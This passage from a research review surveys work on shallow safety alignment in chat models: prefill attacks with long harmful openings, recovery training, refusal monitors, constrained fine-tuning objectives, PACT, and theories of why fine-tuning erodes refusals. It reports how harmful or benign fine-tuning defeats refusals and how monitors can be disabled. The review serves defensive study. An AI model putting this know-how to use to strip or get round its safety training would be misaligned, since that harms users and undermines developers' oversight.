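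The protection extended roughly as far into a response as the harmful openings used in training. When the team trained with openings of at most five tokens, the attack success rate was 3.0% against a five-token opening but 41.8% against a 40-token one. When they trained with openings of up to 100 tokens, the rate was only 6.7% even against a 160-token opening. Both versions trained on the same 256 triplets, so extra refusals alone can't explain the difference.

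Recovery training also helped against benign fine-tuning. After standard fine-tuning on Samsum, the ASR was 2.1% on plain harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the original model, and 3.8% on the database queries, compared with 15.4%. Recovery training reduced the effect of harmful fine-tuning but did not prevent it. The 100 harmful examples still raised the ASR to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. Some of the benefit may come simply from having more safety data, which Hsiung and colleagues found to matter on its own.

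### Openings of hundreds of tokens

A model trained to switch to a refusal within 100 tokens may not have learned to do so in general. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested this with far longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025). They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length, averaging over 3,500 tokens, and used the first part of each answer as a prefill. A defence passed if a recognisable refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that stopped complying without such a phrase would count as failing.

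Models with recovery training refused about 40% of the time after a 500-token opening. The chat model Gemma-2-9B refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time across four sets of requests, while the version without recovery training almost never refused. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues regard as deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery examples make models fail later in a response but don't prevent the failure.

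Benign fine-tuning also undid the added depth quickly. Fifty updates on Alpaca cut the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate after a 100-token harmful opening from about 90% to 10%. A difference in tests may explain the apparent contradiction with the 2024 result. Qi and colleagues sent plain requests to the fine-tuned model, whereas Zhang and colleagues started the harmful answer for it. Recovery training may help a model keep refusing from the start after fine-tuning, while its ability to stop partway through a harmful answer remains easy to remove.

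Zhang and colleagues' own method does not change the model's weights. A chat template contains markers that announce the start of the assistant's answer, and when the model refuses, it normally does so straight after them. The method inserts these markers again in the middle of an answer. In one version, the software does this at intervals on a separate copy of the text and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the main answer. On Gemma, this version caught between 79.2% and 93.6% of the harmful answers after 500 tokens. Like PTST, the method relies on template text that safety training has already linked with refusing.

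The second version reads the model's internal state at the inserted markers and passes it to a linear classifier, which the team trained on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. It caught nearly 100% of harmful answers at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. After 1,000 updates on Alpaca, it still caught over 99% at a depth of 100 tokens. The false alarm rate was 0.4% on harmless prompts chosen to sound alarming and at most 1.8% on each of seven ordinary tests. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

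These figures are impressive, but they measure how well a monitor works more than how well the model is aligned. IBM's separate safety classifier, Granite Guardian, caught between 95.6% and 99.6% on the same Gemma test, so much of the advantage is in speed and memory. Some harmful text can also reach the user before the monitor cuts off the answer, and anyone running their own copy of the model can switch the checks off. The interesting result for the question of shallowness is that information about harm remains easy to detect deep into an answer, even after fine-tuning, when the model no longer acts on it.

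Safety training can also affect later tokens without recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with standard direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across three models, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and average suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The increase is similar in size throughout the answer, so staged training seems to strengthen the effect at every position more than it shifts the effect from early tokens to late ones.

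### Holding the first tokens in place

Qi and colleagues' second remedy accepts that the safety training is shallow and tries to protect it. If refusals depend on the first few tokens, a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could let the rest of the answer change freely while limiting changes at the start. For the *t*-th token *y*ₜ of a training answer, let

Δₜ = log p_original(*y*ₜ) − log p_new(*y*ₜ)

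where both probabilities take the request and the earlier tokens as given. Δₜ starts at zero and becomes negative as fine-tuning makes the token more probable. Their constrained objective replaces the usual loss at each position with

(2/βₜ) log(1 + exp(βₜΔₜ))

The constant βₜ sets how tight the limit is. When it is very small, the objective behaves like ordinary fine-tuning, but when it is very large, the loss drops to nearly zero once a token is at least as probable as it was in the original model.

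The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At the start, Δₜ is zero and the weight is 1, so the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Once a token has become about 2.7 times as probable (a rise of 1 in its log-probability), the weight is 0.24 if βₜ is 2 and 0.95 if βₜ is 0.1. The team set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. The updates therefore soon weaken much more on the opening tokens than on later ones, where they stay close to full strength.

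Because the limit does nothing at first, the team also used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. They tested the two parts separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an ASR of 1.5% before fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning data | Standard | Standard with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
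| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

The full method kept the ASR low in every case. On Samsum, the score for overlap with the reference summaries fell only slightly, from 51.7% to 50.1%. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%, which is hard to justify because standard fine-tuning had hardly harmed safety on this test. Gemma lost almost no safety on any of the three harmless datasets, so there was little for the method to prevent.

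Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the constraint, not the warm-up. The table supports this for harmful data but mostly not for harmless data. Warm-up alone brought the Samsum figure down to 3.8% with no loss of quality, while the constraint without warm-up left it at 23.1%. This supports the suspicion that large early updates cause much of the damage from harmless data, but it also means that a customer with harmless data might get nearly all the protection from warm-up, a routine training setting.

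The team also tested whether the limit needs to be tighter at the start of the answer. When βₜ was 2 throughout the answer, the model stayed safe but scored only 2.1% on GSM8K. When it was 0.1 throughout, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the ASR to 86.2%. A tighter limit at the start therefore seems to matter when the data are harmful.

### Fifty tokens at every position

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, chose which tokens to protect by what they were instead of where they appeared. They looked through a chat model's safe answers to harmful questions for tokens to which the model gave much higher probability than its base model did. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma. When they boosted the top 50 in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the ASR fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Boosting random tokens made almost no difference. Blocking the 50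 tokens raised the ASR only to 41.5%, so the model had other ways to avoid a harmful answer.

Their method, called PACT, adds a penalty during fine-tuning when the model's relative preferences among these 50 tokens drift from the original's. It applies at every position in the answer. They compared it with Qi and colleagues' constrained objective on 5,000 training examples, replacing up to a tenth of them with harmful ones. These are the ASRs on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, after fine-tuning Qwen's chat model to sort news stories by topic:

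| Harmful share of the data | Standard | Constrained objective | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 93.0% | 42.0% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |

The original model's ASR was 7.0%, so the harmless data barely weakened its safety, and the top row can't show which method handles benign fine-tuning better. PACT was also slightly less accurate there, at 88.6% compared with 90.9% for standard fine-tuning. PACT's advantage is large when harmful data is mixed in. On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, the constrained objective left an ASR of 80.0% and no gain in maths, as accuracy was 55.95% compared with 56.56% before fine-tuning. PACT reached 80.89% accuracy with an ASR of 29.5%.

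The constrained objective did far worse here than in the original paper's tests. Wang and colleagues used newer models, a different judge and batches of two examples instead of 64, any of which could contribute to the difference. But work since 2024 has shown that protecting only the opening tokens is insufficient, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Offset Learning* that attackers have bypassed defences of this kind.

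In PACT's own tests, the choice of 50 tokens mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Limiting the penalty from the whole vocabulary to those tokens lowered the HarmBench figure only from 73.0% to 69.0%, and giving more weight to the most distinctive ones lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the predictions that the fine-tuned model had to match. The original model's preference for refusal words weakens when its input includes a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, so Wang and colleagues blended in the predictions it makes with the request hidden. In the final version, they applied this correction most strongly near the start of the answer, where refusals usually begin.

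## 2025 and 2026: is the weakness built into training or caused by poor settings?

On his homepage, Lyu asks why models fail in extreme cases, given that machine learning usually optimises average performance. He also asks which security problems are unavoidable, and whether a systematic method "like cryptography" could one day solve a large class of safety problems for good. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme would mean solving a problem nobody knows how to solve quickly, which rules out many attacks. PTST and safety recovery examples have no such proof, since their developers could only test them against attacks they knew.

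Whether a guarantee is possible depends partly on why refusals are so fragile. Some theorists argue that standard training makes them fragile no matter how carefully developers do it, while others attribute most of the damage to poor training settings.

### A robust network that training misses

Lyu has studied the first of his questions in a much simpler setting than language models. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, analyses small networks that sort data points into two classes.

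The points form *k* clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another, and each cluster belongs to one class. A network with one hidden layer could use a separate neuron for each cluster, but the team proved that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, gives each neuron an average of the cluster centres. Both networks classify ordinary points almost perfectly. However, the averaging network is fooled by a well-chosen change to the input only about 1/√*k* as large as the network with separate neurons could withstand, or a tenth as large with 100 clusters.

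Training did find the robust network when the labels identified the cluster and not just the class. Experiments on artificial data and two standard image collections also showed averaging, and more detailed labels made the networks more robust. The proof does not cover refusals, but it is a clear example of the failure Lyu asks about, in which a robust solution exists but ordinary training finds a fragile one that does equally well on average.

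### No gradient once harm is settled

In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026), a computer scientist at Cambridge, makes a similar argument about chat models. Qi and colleagues had suggested that nothing in safety training rewards a model for staying safe beyond the first few tokens. Young turns this into a theorem about methods that score whole answers, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

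Suppose every finished answer has a harm score between 0 and 1. After *t* tokens, let *h*ₜ be the expected score, averaged over all the ways the model might finish the answer. Safety training changes the weights to lower average harm, and Young proves that the gradient of average harm is a sum with one term for each position:

∇ E[harm] = Σₜ E[ Cov( *h*ₜ , ∇ log p(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens) ) ]

The second quantity in the covariance is the direction the weights would move to make the token *y*ₜ more probable. Earlier changes in expected harm drop out because they are already fixed when the model picks this token, and later ones because they average to zero.

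At a position with two equally likely next tokens, one might lead to an expected harm of 0.9 and the other to 0.1. The slope of average harm with respect to the more harmful token's log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2, so training makes that token less likely. If both tokens lead to an expected harm of 0.9, the slope is zero because neither token is better than the other, even though the answer is still very harmful.

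So if the first *k* tokens determine how harmful an answer will be, later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. Young concludes that more data or better optimisation can't produce deep alignment unless the objective changes. A second result shows that when harm is only mostly determined, the less a token can change expected harm, the smaller its contribution to the gradient must be.

The second case is the realistic one. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a five-token harmful opening led Llama-2-7B-Chat to a harmful answer less than half the time, so the opening did not determine whether the answer was harmful. But the gradient averages over text the model writes itself, and an aligned model seldom writes a harmful opening. That alone would make the signal from later positions weak.

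The simplest version of the theory also gives each position its own parameters. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token can shift later predictions too. Young predicts that these shifts make the aligned model differ from its base model without making it more likely to recover from a harmful opening. Researchers could test this directly, but the paper reports no experiments.

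### What a recovery penalty buys

Young proposes showing the model harmful openings during training and penalising it at each position for giving too little probability to "recovery tokens" such as "Sorry". At positions where the response's harmfulness is already determined, the best trade-off between reducing this penalty and staying close to the base model raises the log-odds of recovery by a fixed amount.

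If the base model has a 1% chance of recovering, the odds are 1 to 99. Raising the log-odds by 5 multiplies the odds by about 148, to roughly 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance. The KL divergence from the base model at that position is then about 2.1. If the chance starts at 0.01%, the same increase raises it to only about 1.5%, so the penalty has to be much larger where recovery is very rare in ordinary text.

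The penalty can also shrink with depth to limit the total change to the model. If it shrinks by 1% per token, an increase of 5 at the first token becomes 1.85 at the hundredth, which would raise a 1% chance of recovery to only 6%.

This gives a reason why safety recovery examples work, since they also put harmful openings into training. But Young assumes a known, fixed measure of harm and ideal optimisation at every position, and a token such as "I" or "Sorry" doesn't guarantee a refusal. The theory also covers only safety training, so it can explain why refusals come to depend on the opening tokens, but not why fine-tuning on school maths would weaken them.

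### Fine-tuning that bends towards refusals

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), by Springer, Lee and six colleagues, all at Princeton, addresses that later stage. It starts from the question of why harmless fine-tuning often damages safety, given Wei and colleagues' finding that refusals depend on a small share of the weights. In a space with billions of dimensions, an unrelated update should almost entirely miss a few sensitive directions.

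For a small change Δθ to the weights, they approximate the loss of safety as

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predictions on safety data change when the weights move in a given direction. Their argument requires that F is large in only a few directions, that the fine-tuning gradient is at first nearly perpendicular to them, and that the gradient turns towards them as the weights change.

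An invented model with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows the effect. Both start at zero. Refusals depend only on *y*, and changing it damages them by ½λ*y*². The fine-tuning loss is −*x* − *cxy*. The first update changes only *x*, because the slope in *y* is zero. Once *x* is positive, increasing *y* also lowers the loss. After a short time *t*, *x* is about *t*, *y* is about *ct*²/2, and the damage is about λ*c*²*t*⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. If the slope in *y* had been nonzero from the start, doubling the time would have multiplied the damage by only about 4.

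On this account, a defence that checks only the first update can miss the danger. Blocking a fixed set of directions may also fail, because the sensitive directions can shift during training.

Springer and colleagues call the damage structurally inevitable, but that holds only when all three conditions do. They did not measure the third, which would take too much computation for a large model, so the fourth-power law remains untested. The proof also assumes that an error term can be ignored. That term may grow with the cube of training time, in which case it could exceed the fourth-power term early in training.

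Their experiments test the simpler idea that fine-tuning does more damage when the total change in the weights overlaps more with the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the harmfulness of the models' answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5. When they updated all the weights, overlap was generally higher for openly harmful data and bad medical or financial advice than for harmless data. Overlap did not identify the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected as damaging, although fine-tuning on these examples raised the harmfulness score of Llama-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 3.70.

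Overlap also predicted harmfulness poorly with LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it trains only small add-on matrices. The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama scored 1.10 after LoRA training on either Samsum or GSM8K, slightly below its original score. The measure also requires the finished weight change, so a customer would have to fine-tune the model before learning the risk.

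*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a different geometric account. In its experiments, safety training made the model's internal handling of safety less sensitive to weight changes, and harmless fine-tuning then concentrated the sensitivity in late layers. The model still represented safety internally, but the link from that representation to a refusal broke down. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that information about harm stays easy to detect after fine-tuning. The breakdown also occurred without the unusual training examples whose gradients conflict most with refusals, so filtering those out would not be enough to prevent it.

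### When safety data and task data overlap

Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data gives the procedure a reason to preserve refusals. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, ask how much task performance this costs. If λ is the weight on the safety examples, they prove that the loss of performance is at most

λ Σ P_safe(*x*) · D( safe answers to *x* ‖ task answers to *x* )

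The sum runs over inputs *x* that occur in both datasets, P_safe(*x*) is how often *x* occurs in the safety data, and D is the KL divergence. The two datasets conflict only where they give different answers to the same input, so the bound is zero if they share no inputs.

This may be relevant to prompt templates, although Chen and colleagues do not make the connection. The template is part of the model's input, so a safety prompt used only with the safety examples would remove any exact overlap. But the theorem can't explain PTST by itself, because PTST adds no safety examples, and a maths problem and a request for malware are different inputs under any template. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to learn the right answer to each input separately, but in a real network, learning to answer one question can change the answer to another.

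In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a looser kind of overlap seemed to matter. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, a collection of general instructions that stood in for safety data, then fine-tuned it on other datasets while continuing to train on Orca. Task performance fell least with code-editing data, which has little in common with Orca, and fell more with Alpaca, which is more similar. The researchers measured how well the model predicted the example answers and did not test refusals.

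They also analysed keeping the fine-tuned weights close to the original ones, a strategy that needs no safety data. The increase in safety loss is then at most the distance the weights move times the steepness of the safety loss nearby. In their tests this preserved the original behaviour well but limited what the model could learn.

### Gentler training

If it matters how far fine-tuning moves the model's weights, smaller and steadier updates should do less damage. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor settings cause much of the harm that others treat as unavoidable. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, and the number of batches combined before each update.

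They also tried averaging the weights during training. After each update, the software replaces the running average with η times the old average plus (1 − η) times the current weights. These are their ASRs after fine-tuning on Dolly:

| Model | Test | Standard settings | Tuned settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdvBench | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.50% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | WildJailbreak | 57.50% | 48.85% | 37.25% |
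| Qwen2.5-3B | AdvBench | 63.46% | 13.27% | 3.08% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | WildJailbreak | 83.10% | 66.70% | 70.55% |
| Phi-3-3B | AdvBench | 49.04% | 18.27% | 1.54% |
| Phi-3-3B | WildJailbreak | 79.95% | 65.65% | 49.35% |

Tuned settings greatly improve safety on AdvBench's blunt requests without any safety examples. They also raised Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of instruction following, from 4.46 to 4.89. The safety improvement agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that gradually warming up the learning rate prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning on Samsum.

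The gains are smaller on WildJailbreak, whose requests use tricks to get past refusals. The comparison doesn't include the models' rates before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the remaining weakness was already there.

It is unclear why averaging works so well. Kim and colleagues say that it retains knowledge from the original model, but at their recommended η of 0.25, the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten updates. Raising η to 0.4 reduced the ASR on AdvBench to zero but also lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29.

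Their results don't refute the view that refusals are inherently fragile. When they added random noise to Llama's weights, refusals broke down while general performance was still declining only slowly. Springer and colleagues' theory also predicts a large benefit from smaller updates. If halving the learning rate halves the distance the weights move, early damage would fall to a sixteenth under the theory's fourth-power law.

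Training settings may explain some of the damage Springer and colleagues saw. They trained Llama-3.2-3B at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, with only two examples per batch. For the 1B model in the same family, Kim and colleagues compared lower rates, from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

### Different tests, different answers

Kim and colleagues' success with Dolly does not show that better settings would have made PTST unnecessary. Lyu and colleagues chose their learning rate for accuracy on the task, and their main task was school maths, where fine-tuning measurably improved the model. Kim and colleagues judged usefulness mainly by MT-Bench, and their main comparison leaves out the original model's score. A low learning rate may appear harmless on a general test like MT-Bench but still reduce accuracy on a specialised task, as stopping early did in Lyu and colleagues' maths training.

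The two papers also measured harm differently. Kim and colleagues' main figures come from keyword matching, while Lyu and colleagues used GPT-4's grades. Keyword matching counts an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase, so a harmless answer without one counts as a successful attack, and a harmful answer that opens with an apology may count as safe. Kim and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, and harm fell by that measure too. The average harm score for Llama after training on Dolly fell from 1.59 to 1.34 with tuned settings and to 1.02 with averaging.

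The choice of test requests may matter more. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 15,000 and 50,000 Orca examples and found attack success rates of 0.0% and 0.19% on AdvBench, which they took as evidence that some instruction data pose no safety risk. Lyu and colleagues measured 36.25% on DirectHarm4 after fine-tuning on 600,000 examples from the related OpenOrca collection. The amount of data and the training settings also differed, so we can't be sure that the choice of test explains the whole gap. But DirectHarm4 had already exposed damage that AdvBench barely showed, so a near-zero result on AdvBench is weak evidence that a model is still safe.

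Fraser and colleagues found swings in safety scores, so it is risky to rank two defences that are a few points apart on a single run. Tests of defences against deliberate attacks have the same problem. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), a Princeton-led team re-tested safeguards designed to survive harmful fine-tuning. Some that had looked durable in their developers' tests failed after changes as small as shuffling the attacker's training data.
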